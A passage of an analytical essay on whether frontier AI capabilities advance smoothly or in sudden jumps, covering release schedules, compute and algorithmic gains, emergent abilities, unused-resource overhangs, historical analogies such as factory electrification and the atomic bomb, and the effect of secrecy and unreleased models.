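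| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 177.4 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

Scores rose by 2.5 points a month on average, and the August model was within half a point of a straight line from the first model to the last. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, scored 179.4, another 2.0 points higher. The sample is small, and it shows only the steps that the public saw, because Anthropic had stronger models that it hadn't released.

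Forethought estimates that training a leading model takes about three months, so a lab that releases one every month or two probably isn't starting from scratch each time. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with additional pretraining. Labs can also improve the training that follows pretraining. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months apart, had the same pretraining loss of 0.279, but the score on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 140.5. One expensive pretraining run can therefore lead to several moderate gains in capability.

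### Larger steps

If a lab on a six-month cycle skips a generation, its next model arrives after a year with a 10-fold gain instead of the usual 3.2-fold. The rise in ECI points is twice the normal size, but it only returns the lab to its old trend. A failed run followed by a successful one has the same effect if the lab kept adding chips and improving its algorithms in the meantime. If the lab repeats the original plan instead, it gets an ordinary gain six months late.

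Short delays have little effect on step size. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November 2026 that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. At tenfold annual growth, six extra weeks of progress would make the step about 1.3 times larger.

New hardware can put a model ahead of the trend. The memory of the available machines limits how large a model a lab can afford to run for its customers, so a new generation of machines may allow a much larger one. This may have happened with Claude Mythos Preview. If a lab expected a 3.2-fold gain in six months and the new machines allow a 10-fold gain, the model arrives half a year early.

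A step like this may appear on one metric and not on another, as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shows. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains log-perplexity, the metric that OpenAI published. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, averaged over a text, so lower is better. GPT-4o had a log-perplexity of 0.904 on a set of OpenAI's own code, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%. Nine months later, GPT-4.5 reached 0.876. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes GPT-4.5 as a larger model.

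OpenAI's models had been improving on this measure by about 0.022 a year, so GPT-4.5 was roughly half a year ahead of the trend from GPT-4o. But it scored only 137 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's earlier o1 model had the same log-perplexity as GPT-4o but scored 142.5, because OpenAI had given it much more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was therefore ahead of the trend in pretraining but behind the frontier in overall capability.

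A developer far ahead of its rivals can also cause large steps in capability, because no other lab's models fill the gaps between its own. If it finds a way to expand faster, the public will not have seen anything close to the result from other labs. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus, with over 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days, when a data centre of that size normally takes one to two years. A leading lab that saved a year this way could have moved well above the trend. xAI had entered the field years after its main rivals, so it used much of the time it saved to catch up with them.

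### How much comes from algorithms

The size of a new cluster matters less if most progress comes from better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

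GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and fivefold annual growth over the three and a half years after its release would have led to runs of more than 5 × 10^27. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a fiftieth of that, which is surprisingly little, though Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN that the Mythos and Fable models may well have used more.

Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, according to 机器之心, because labs need huge amounts of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data. A lab with a cluster ten times larger may therefore use it to speed up research for a year instead of training one model ten times larger. Capability would then improve at a faster rate instead of jumping when the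 new hardware arrived.

Small algorithmic improvements that a lab makes gradually can reach customers as one large step, because many changes to pretraining have to wait for the next full run. If researchers find twelve improvements in six months, and each makes training 10% more efficient, the next model gets all of them at once, for a combined 3.1-fold gain in training efficiency.

### Is innovation lumpy?

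The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that large single discoveries account for little of total innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says research finds that innovation consists mostly of many small advances, with a few bigger ones once in a while. He also points out that citations are spread across papers in much the same way in every academic field. If AI research depended unusually heavily on big advances, he would expect an unusually large share of its citations to go to a few papers. AlphaGo Zero did not persuade him that it does, because one big advance, like one big earthquake, should hardly change our estimate of how common big ones are. He would consider two in a row stronger evidence.

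*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to relying on past patterns in this way, arguing that science progresses by explaining mechanisms and that past rates of economic growth or innovation don't limit what a new mechanism can do. This is a fair warning against treating Hanson's pattern as a law, but it gives no reason to expect a large discovery at any particular time. Citations are also an indirect measure. If papers earned them according to their rank within a field, every field would show the same pattern, however large its best discoveries were. Hanson considered this possibility but thought it unlikely.

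For language models, researchers have measured the size of discoveries directly, with mixed results. The nineteen records in the NanoGPT speedrun, with an average gain of about 15%, fit Hanson's description well, but the Transformer does not. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the Transformer made training about seven times more efficient. That was 20% of all algorithmic gains over nine years, or nearly two years of progress from one invention. Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold for the amounts of computation used in 2017, which would be four years of progress at the same rate of about threefold a year.

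Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that growing training runs may have made algorithmic progress look steadier than it was. They cite an estimate that notable models' training computation grew 4.1-fold a year. On their curves, the Transformer's advantage is proportional to C^0.39, where C is training computation, so it would have grown by

4.1^0.39 ≈ 1.7-fold a year

even if nobody had discovered anything else. An analyst would record this as steady algorithmic progress, when it was really one discovery whose value rose with the supply of chips.

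This effect may be small from one year to the next. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a lab that uses 10^25 operations to train its 2025 model and three times as many for its 2026 model. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the lab measures a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. If it instead tested the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, it might find a 2.5-fold gain. About three quarters of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, would then not depend on the larger run. Davidson guesses that AI companies make comparisons over short periods like this, but the companies haven't published the data needed to check.

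Algorithmic progress can also change speed. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published log-perplexity figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. The fit describes a change in rate, but 13 models are too few to rule out a sudden drop caused by one or two discoveries.

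Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods became available in 2026 and were worth about a threefold increase in effective compute, or about half a year of progress on a trend of tenfold annual growth. Some of the apparent acceleration may also be measurement error. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The change was also much smaller in overall capability. According to 机器之心, the evaluation group METR found that the ECI had not accelerated to the same degree.

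Algorithmic gains are probably smoother than compute gains within a lab, since researchers make many small improvements and can use some of them immediately. They are also harder to foresee. Outsiders can watch a new data centre being built over a year or more, but they may not learn of a threefold improvement in pretraining until a model that uses it comes out.

### Sudden learning within a run

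A smooth overall score can hide sudden changes in particular skills. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, a definition discussed in *Emergence* (2025). Typically, models did no better than chance on a task until they reached a certain size, and larger ones did much better. If a dangerous skill behaved like this, an ordinary step in effective compute could take models from having none of it to most of it.

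Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates these jumps. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, measures such as exact-match accuracy can jump while the probability the model gives each correct token improves smoothly. The arithmetic is the same as for long tasks in which every step has to succeed. Assuming independent errors, if the chance of getting each digit of a five-digit sum right rises from 30% to 60% to 90%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.2% to 8% to 59%.

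Better metrics don't remove every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who found tasks on which performance improved only after pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when they used continuous metrics. But loss doesn't reliably predict emergent behaviour. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites two models that had matching perplexity but differed dramatically in emergent behaviour.

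Chance seems to play a large part in whether a skill appears suddenly as models grow. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on the same data with the same settings, but with different random starting points. As model size increased, some series improved suddenly and others linearly. Individual models tended either to have learned the skill or not, and the probability of learning it could change gradually with size. The experiments used toy models and partially retrained language models, because training many large models from scratch would have cost too much.

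*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirmed the role of the starting point in Pythia, a family of language models, and found that when a skill appears during training is also random. The researchers also altered a few attention heads, the components that let a model relate one part of a text to another, and so produced some skills before the model had learned them naturally.

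These results mean that one model's failure on a test doesn't show that other models of the same size would fail too. If a run of a given size has a 20% chance of learning some skill, a lab that trains one model will probably not see it. If five labs each train a model of that size, and their chances are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one model will learn the skill. The skill would then appear suddenly, without any unusual increase in resources.

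Average performance can improve smoothly even if models learn individual skills suddenly. If a benchmark covers 1,000 equally weighted skills, and models learn each one suddenly but at different times, each skill raises the score by only a tenth of a percentage point. By late 2026, this had become a common way to reconcile the two sides. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, accepts that average performance improves steadily but says that individual capabilities can change sharply, and that trends fitted to small models are of limited use for predicting what larger ones will do.

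Pachocki expects this problem to return soon. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes his prediction that further transformative capabilities will appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November 2026. If log-perplexity keeps falling at the same rate as since February, OpenAI will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. Pachocki doesn't know what the new capabilities will be and says developers may not yet be testing for them.

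## Delays in recognizing what unused resources are worth

If a model gains a capability that nobody is testing for, its developer may not learn for months that it has something valuable. Before anyone can use a stock of resources, people have to discover a method that works, become convinced that it will keep working on a larger scale, and build what it needs. Each step can be delayed. People can miss a discovery even when the evidence is in the laboratory, as they did with nuclear fission. A company may see a method succeed in a small test but refuse to pay for a large one, or it may have paid and still be waiting for its data centre.

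Unused resources accumulate while people don't know how to use them or don't believe that doing so is worthwhile. If developers have to build data centres first, they put those resources to use more gradually. Suppose the largest training run that developers can afford grows fivefold a year, but for two years nobody thinks a larger run is worthwhile. After those two years, a developer could afford a run 25 times larger. If it can start that run on existing chips, users get two years of growth in one release. If it first has to open new data centres over the course of a year, the affordable run grows fivefold again in that time, so the developer has to expand its runs 125-fold to catch up, or about 1.5-fold a month.

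### From the Transformer to ChatGPT

Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that the loss of such models fell predictably with more parameters, data and computation. That May, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than ten times as large as any neural network trained before it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern describes most people's surprise that such an increase in size did not bring diminishing returns.

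The surprise did not immediately convince people. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls "much scoffing" that it was wasteful to train a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate benchmark gains.

In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, published in July 2020, Andy Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger "100x larger projects" at companies like Google and Facebook within months. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computation and perhaps another $10 million in labour. At the same prices, the computation for a run 100 times larger would cost $500 million, and Jones thought that better use of cheaper chips could lower those prices more than tenfold. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. Google's self-driving sister company Waymo was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from market.

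Jones also considered what might run short besides money. Text seemed plentiful, since the world's 130 million books alone contained more than the roughly 10 trillion words that a model 1,000 times larger would need. Chips were a more serious problem. By Jones's estimate, GPT-3 had needed about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so a project 100 times larger would have taken a full quarter's supply. Several companies could not have run such projects at once without waiting for new production or taking chips from other users.

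Sceptics had some evidence. OpenAI's scaling analysis suggested that the trend would break at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation, and GPT-3 had already used about 3,600. One commenter replied that this estimate was very vague and that the break might come at up to 100 times as much computation. But an executive who read the research in 2020 could reasonably have worried that a hundredfold expansion would go past the point where more computation helped.

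Jones answered a similar doubt by arguing that even if there was a 30% chance that Google was right to hold back, a 70% chance of being first with a technology worth a trillion dollars easily justified spending a billion. Gwern explained in a comment on the post why the large labs might disagree. Google Brain, one of Google's two AI labs, was too focused on practical, short-term work for expensive speculation. DeepMind, the other, expected to build general intelligence piece by piece, using the brain as a model. OpenAI had less money than either and no hope of beating DeepMind with the same approach, so it had more reason to bet on scale.

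The hundredfold projects did not appear on schedule. Nine months later, Jones called the post "shrill" and admitted that persuading people with large budgets had been much harder than expected. Jones had also reacted strongly to GPT-3 and assumed that others had too, but almost nobody had.

GPT-4, released almost three years after GPT-3, used about 64 times as much computation. That is an increase of 4.4 times a year, in line with the trend of 4 to 5 times a year in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*. Jones later interpreted "months" as at most 18 months. A training run with 100 times GPT-3's computation within 18 months would have been about a year and a half ahead of that trend.

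Spending grew even more slowly. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most computation-heavy training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost of a run would rise from $5 million in 2020 to about $1 billion in 2026, six years after Jones argued that a $1 billion run was already affordable.

Belief in scaling spread from company to company. Gwern judged that both Google Brain and DeepMind had moved a long way towards it by 2022. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November then persuaded investors and customers. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown 70% a year since early 2023 and reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025.

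This surge of money did not visibly break the trend in training runs. Epoch AI (2026) still gives a single growth rate, fivefold a year, for the computation used to train frontier language models since 2020. The new investment may have sustained the trend after older budgets would have run out. Jones was right that the money existed, but the companies that had it changed their minds at different times and then had to wait for chips.

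### How much a developer could redirect

Late recognition can cause a jump only if the resources already exist and someone can redirect them quickly. This puts a ceiling on the jump. If a developer already uses a share s of the world's AI computing power, then

maximum gain = 1 ÷ s

because it can't take more than everything. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) provides tentative estimates of these shares for the end of 2025. OpenAI used 10–15% of the computing power in operation. The five best-supplied developers, which also include Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs at Google and Meta, probably used less than half between them.

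OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so the ceilings convert into years as follows:

| Developer's share | Maximum gain | Years of growth at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | 2.2 |
| 10% | 10-fold | 1.7 |
| 15% | 6.7-fold | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2-fold | 0.5 |

A small developer could gain far more relative to its own past, but that would not raise the frontier any further. If a start-up with 0.1% of the world's chips took over all the others, its computing power would rise 1,000-fold, but it would have only about 7 to 10 times what OpenAI had before. With equally good algorithms, a tenfold gain is worth about 15 ECI points. The frontier has recently been rising by 14 points a year, so even this impossible takeover would advance it by only about a year.

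Realistic transfers are much smaller. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of it. Giving DeepMind the rest would only slightly more than double its supply, and Google would have to abandon its cloud customers and the systems that choose what users see. Meta could make a similar choice, but its recommendation systems support its core business. Still, the decision would involve few people, because the five largest cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

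In one large transfer in 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 added at most 30%. At fourfold annual growth, a 30% increase takes about ten weeks.

A single training run could grow by a larger factor than the lab's total supply of chips, because labs use most of their chips for other things. A lab that held a tenth of the world's computing power and put a tenth of its own into its largest run could in theory make that run 100 times larger, but it would have to stop serving customers and running experiments, and also take everyone else's chips. Moving computation within the lab is easier because it needs no new investors or suppliers.

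The potential gain from redirecting computing power is also shrinking. Epoch AI imagines that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their supply each year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Taking over all the world's computing power would multiply their supply by 5 at the start, by 2.5 once they held 40%, and by about 1.25 once they held 80%.

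### Waiting for construction

Computation beyond the ceiling has to come from new chips and data centres. Suppose a discovery makes it worthwhile to use 1,000 times as much computation as a leading lab now has. Redirection supplies at most the first factor of ten. If the world's stock then keeps tripling every year, as it did in 2025, the remaining factor of 100 takes 4.2 years, even if the lab gets every chip.

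More money increases computing capacity only slowly, because data centres and chip factories take years to build. Even upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years, partly because the equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. Extrapolating OpenAI's growth in mid-2025 gave a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but allowing for longer waits moved the date to about 2035. Governments or determined companies could shorten some of these waits, for instance by getting permits before funding is secured.

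Long waits also make investors slower to believe in larger expansions, because those who pay for one expansion at a time have to wait longer to see what each larger one earns. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

### Ideas that lie unused

The ceiling on redirected hardware doesn't limit how long people can overlook an idea. Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it goes almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts attention. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured this for 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its year of publication to those in its peak year, then added up how far it fell short of the line each year:

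B = sum of (line − citations) ÷ max(1, citations)

A paper with no citations until its tenth year, when it gets 100, scores 450, enough to put it among the top 1,000. If it had also received five citations a year from its first year to its ninth, it would score 81.

Ke and colleagues found that sleeping beauties and ordinary papers lie on a continuous range, with some extreme cases. A 1958 paper on making graphite oxide began to attract many citations in 2007. A 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, on what is now called principal component analysis, began to do so in 2002. Researchers outside the original field often made the rediscovery. For about 80% of the top sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines.

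How common delayed recognition is depends on how it is defined. Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *The occurrence of ‘Sleeping Beauty’ publications in medical research*, found that about one in a thousand medical papers with few or no citations in their first five years went on to average at least five a year over the next five. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* cites an earlier estimate of 1.3 in 10,000 for papers that became highly cited after initial neglect. In the most recent medical data, doubling the period of neglect cut the number of papers that were later recognized about eightfold.

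These studies are good evidence that experts can neglect published work for decades, but citations don't measure when an idea became useful or when people started using it. Statisticians were using principal component analysis long before 2002, so that paper's late burst of citations partly reflects changes in how researchers give credit. Other ideas may have needed a material or machine that wasn't yet available, in which case earlier recognition would have achieved little. The same is true of an AI method that needs far larger computers than its inventors have.

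Companies may also notice useful research before other scientists do. Van Raan and Winnink found that a rapidly growing fraction of medical sleeping beauties were cited in patents before their scientific awakening. This supports the market argument when an idea has an obvious commercial use, though a patent citation shows only that an inventor knew of the paper.

### Electric motors in factories

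Factory owners knew about electric motors for decades before they got most of the benefit. In 1900, steam engines still provided around 80% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to Devine (1983). Electric motors provided about 78% by 1929, roughly 45 years after a factory first used one.

In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute much of the delay in gains from factory electrification to owners having little reason to replace steam-powered factories that still worked. These factories drove their machines through long overhead shafts and belts, and many owners simply added an electric motor to turn a section of the old shafting. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order the work required, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one department without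 stopping the whole plant. Cheaper electricity after about 1914 and heavy investment in new plants in the 1920s made these changes worthwhile.

American manufacturing productivity, measured as output per unit of labour and capital combined, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. It then rose by 76% between 1919 and 1929, or 5.8% a year. If we take 1% as the old trend, productivity ended the decade about 47 years ahead of it, but an average year added no more than about five years to that lead. The growth rate increased greatly without a sudden jump in productivity.

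Electrification was one of several causes. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, real industrial wages were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers reorganized work and hired more selectively. David and Wright think these changes reinforced one another. AI developers can replace software much faster than manufacturers could replace buildings, but customers who have to reorganize their work around AI may take years, even after they recognize its value.

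### What investors might still be missing

Bond markets offer one way to test whether investors now take AI seriously. If people expect to be much richer in the future, they have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise. Fear of extinction should have the same effect, since people have little reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. Greater uncertainty pushes rates down, because people save more as a precaution.

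*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

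Investors therefore seem to respond to AI news, but yields fell, whereas a simple growth boom would raise them. In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. If the effect on growth were permanent and added up over 30 releases, it would total about 1.5 points a year, which is hard to believe because that is most of the growth Americans are used to.

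Other explanations are compatible with optimism about AI. Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept lower yields. AI might also enrich people who save a large part of their income, and they would buy more bonds. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. Yields may therefore depend on who investors expect to profit from AI as well as on how much total growth they expect.

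These results make it unlikely that investors are ignoring AI, but they can't show whether investors are estimating the size of its effects correctly. Analysts still disagree widely about how large those effects will be. In 2025, an economic model called GATE implied that the world should immediately invest $25 trillion in AI, a result that Epoch AI calls dubious. Actual investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

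Spending gives clearer evidence that one kind of neglect has shrunk. In 2020, the three companies in Jones's argument had combined annual budgets about 20,000 times the computing cost of GPT-3. If training costs have kept rising 2.4-fold a year, a leading training run now costs about $1 billion. Epoch AI's trend implies that the five largest cloud companies' capital spending will total $770 billion in 2026, less than 1,000 times the cost of that run. Most of this money is already going into AI. Chips are also scarce, so new enthusiasm for AI would raise their price before it could increase the supply. By May 2026, the price of an hour on a graphics chip had already risen about 30% that year.

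Developers could still overlook a useful method. They can now run an experiment of GPT-3's size for a tiny fraction of a large lab's budget, so if a neglected idea works at that scale, a single team that believes in it can show that it does. But supporters of an idea whose value appears only in a billion-dollar run have to convince someone at one of the few companies that can pay for it.

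## Secrecy and unreleased models

A company that finds something valuable may keep quiet about it. If it improves its models steadily but rarely shows them to anyone, outsiders see a jump even though the frontier, counting unreleased models, moved steadily. Secrecy can also make the frontier itself jump. If it keeps rivals from using some kind of slack, the company that knows about the slack can then use a large amount of it at once.

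### A steady developer that publishes once a year

Suppose a lab's best model gains 1.25 ECI points every month, or 15 a year, and the lab releases its best model each January.

| Date | Best internal model | Best public model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, after the release | 150.0 | 150.0 | 0 |
| April | 153.8 | 150.0 | 3.8 |
| July | 157.5 | 150.0 | 7.5 |
| October | 161.3 | 150.0 | 11.3 |
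| Next January, before the release | 165.0 | 150.0 | 15.0 |

The frontier takes twelve small steps, while the public sees one large but predictable one.

The schedule becomes more misleading if the lab's pace changes. Suppose it doubles in April. By the next January, the best model scores 176.3, when outsiders expected 165. The extra 11.3 points would have taken nine months at the old pace, so the release looks like a nine-month jump, although lab staff had been watching the faster pace since spring. A government that relies on public models still loses those nine months, but one that could test internal models would probably notice the change by early summer.

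### How a secret can move the frontier

The market argument holds only if slack is visible, and Yudkowsky objected that some of it is secret. Suppose a lab discovers a training method that will eventually raise effective compute 27-fold through three rounds of development, each of which triples it. If the method is public, several labs race to develop it. The first lab to finish a round will probably train a model straight away, because waiting would let a rival take its customers. If effective compute normally triples every year, the frontier rises in three steps, each equal to one year's progress. If only one lab knows the method, it can finish all three rounds before training a large model, and the frontier then rises by three years' progress in one step.

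Secrecy contributes to a sudden jump by keeping competitors from building the intermediate models, but the lab must also skip those models itself. If it trains a model after each round and uses it internally, the frontier still rises in three steps, though nobody outside the lab sees the first two.

Secrecy also keeps down the price of the chips a lab needs to exploit an overhang. If everyone learned that a new algorithm made each chip ten times more valuable, rents would soon rise. A lab that keeps the algorithm to itself can rent chips at the old price until its own demand pushes the price up, which might not take long in a shortage like the one in 2026.

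### The atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons came out of a secret project and produced one of the largest jumps on record. The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the mass of TNT needed to do the work of one kilogram of it. According to Grace, it rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and then to about 4,500 in 1945. Extending the old trend gives

years early ≈ 1,000 × log(4,500 ÷ 2) ÷ log(2 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 5,600

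AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and gets about 7,000 years. Assuming a linear trend still gives more than 3,000 years.

The size of the jump comes mainly from physics. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release far more by splitting nuclei. If every nucleus in a kilogram of plutonium split, it would release as much energy as nearly 20,000 tonnes of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb released only about a four-thousandth of that per kilogram of its total weight, because most of the weight was casing and conventional explosive and most of the plutonium didn't split. That was still over 2,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the best chemical explosive releases.

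Critical mass helps explain why no weaker bombs came first. Below a certain amount of material, a chain reaction dies out without a nuclear explosion. Even the Hiroshima bomb, a simple design that wasted most of its uranium, had a relative effectiveness of about 3,400. But AI Impacts attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy and doesn't think the chain reaction was directly responsible. A commenter in the forum discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* adds that nuclear power does not seem to have been a major discontinuity, and suggests that war is unusually sensitive to energy density. Weight matters more for a bomb, which a plane has to carry, than for the fuel burned in a power station.

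Scientists recognized fission late, which left little time to develop the atomic bomb gradually. Enrico Fermi's team bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 without realizing that nuclei were splitting, and chemists in Berlin identified fission only in December 1938. Grace points out that by the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth trying to develop one on a huge scale.

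The Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 money, most of it on factories and fissile material. This concentrated spending produced the bomb sooner but had little effect on the size of the jump. Explosives had been improving by only about 0.14% a year, so a ten-year delay would have reduced the bomb's lead over that trend by only ten years, out of several thousand.

Secrecy explains almost none of the atomic bomb's jump in explosive power, because an open project would have produced an equally powerful bomb. But it helps explain why Japan had no warning and why the United States remained the only nuclear power for four years.

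Cost-effectiveness did not clearly jump at all. AI Impacts estimates these costs, mostly in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One additional atomic bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average atomic bomb, including the cost of the project, 1946 | $111,000 |
| Planned American arsenal of 3,000 weapons, 2013 | $400 |

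The comparison is rough, since the figures for conventional explosives cover only the material, not the rest of the bomb. But an air force that cared only about explosive power per dollar had no obvious reason to switch to atomic bombs in 1945.

The bomb is therefore a poor example of secrecy causing a jump. Its builders exploited a gap in nature that would have existed no matter who found it first, and nobody has identified a comparable gap in AI.

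### Mathematics from an unreleased model

OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026 showed how much progress a lab can make before the public sees it. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), published on September 8, presents an internal model's proof that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question open for about 90 years. On October 6, the company released 722 more manuscripts by the same model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these manuscripts fall into 372 families of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

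If each family corresponds to roughly one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. Without the total, outsiders could not have known whether the model could solve most open problems or only a few of the thousands it was tried on. A group of mathematicians had asked AI labs for this information a week earlier, in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026).

The burst of papers is poor evidence of how quickly the model's ability grew. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Even if every manuscript counts as a separate result, the total is about 2,200 hours, which 90 parallel sessions could complete in a day. A lab can improve a model over many months and then find out in a few days what it can do.

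Some evidence also points to a real jump. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's statement that a "step change in performance" of the internal model had encouraged it to attempt such problems. Its agents needed about 88 hours for Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems before a breakthrough on August 15, making extensive use of Claude and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Experts using existing AI tools were therefore already making progress in the area, but the unreleased model was far faster and needed much less human work.

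AGMAI asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians can't use. According to Constantin, the group fears a "two-tier system" in which the labs outpace everyone else. OpenAI answers that such tests help it develop better tools for scientists. The tests also show outsiders early what unreleased models can do, provided the lab publishes the results. If labs waited until release to run them, access would be more equal, but the public would learn of a model's abilities later.

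### Two labs find the same kind of weakness

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in the preceding months. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when, so the date of the announcement doesn't show when the models became capable of this work.

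Outsiders had seen a smaller advance in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected users. One substantially weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on, but anyone who followed the July work had about four months' notice that AI was improving in this field.

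Parallel discovery suggests that such secrets don't last long. Suppose a capable rival takes T months on average to make the same discovery and is equally likely to succeed at any moment. If there are n such rivals working independently, the first succeeds after T ÷ n months on average, and

chance that the secret lasts t months = e^(−nt ÷ T)

If T is 12 months, the results are:

| Capable rivals | Average time until one succeeds | Chance that the secret lasts six months |
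|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 61% |
| 2 | 6 months | 37% |
| 4 | 3 months | 14% |

One coincidence isn't enough to determine T, however. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their exact discovery dates. Even if we knew the discoveries were three months apart, a 95% confidence interval for T would run from less than one month to almost ten years. The two labs also have similar models and presumably ran similar tests, so a developer with a weaker model might take much longer than either.

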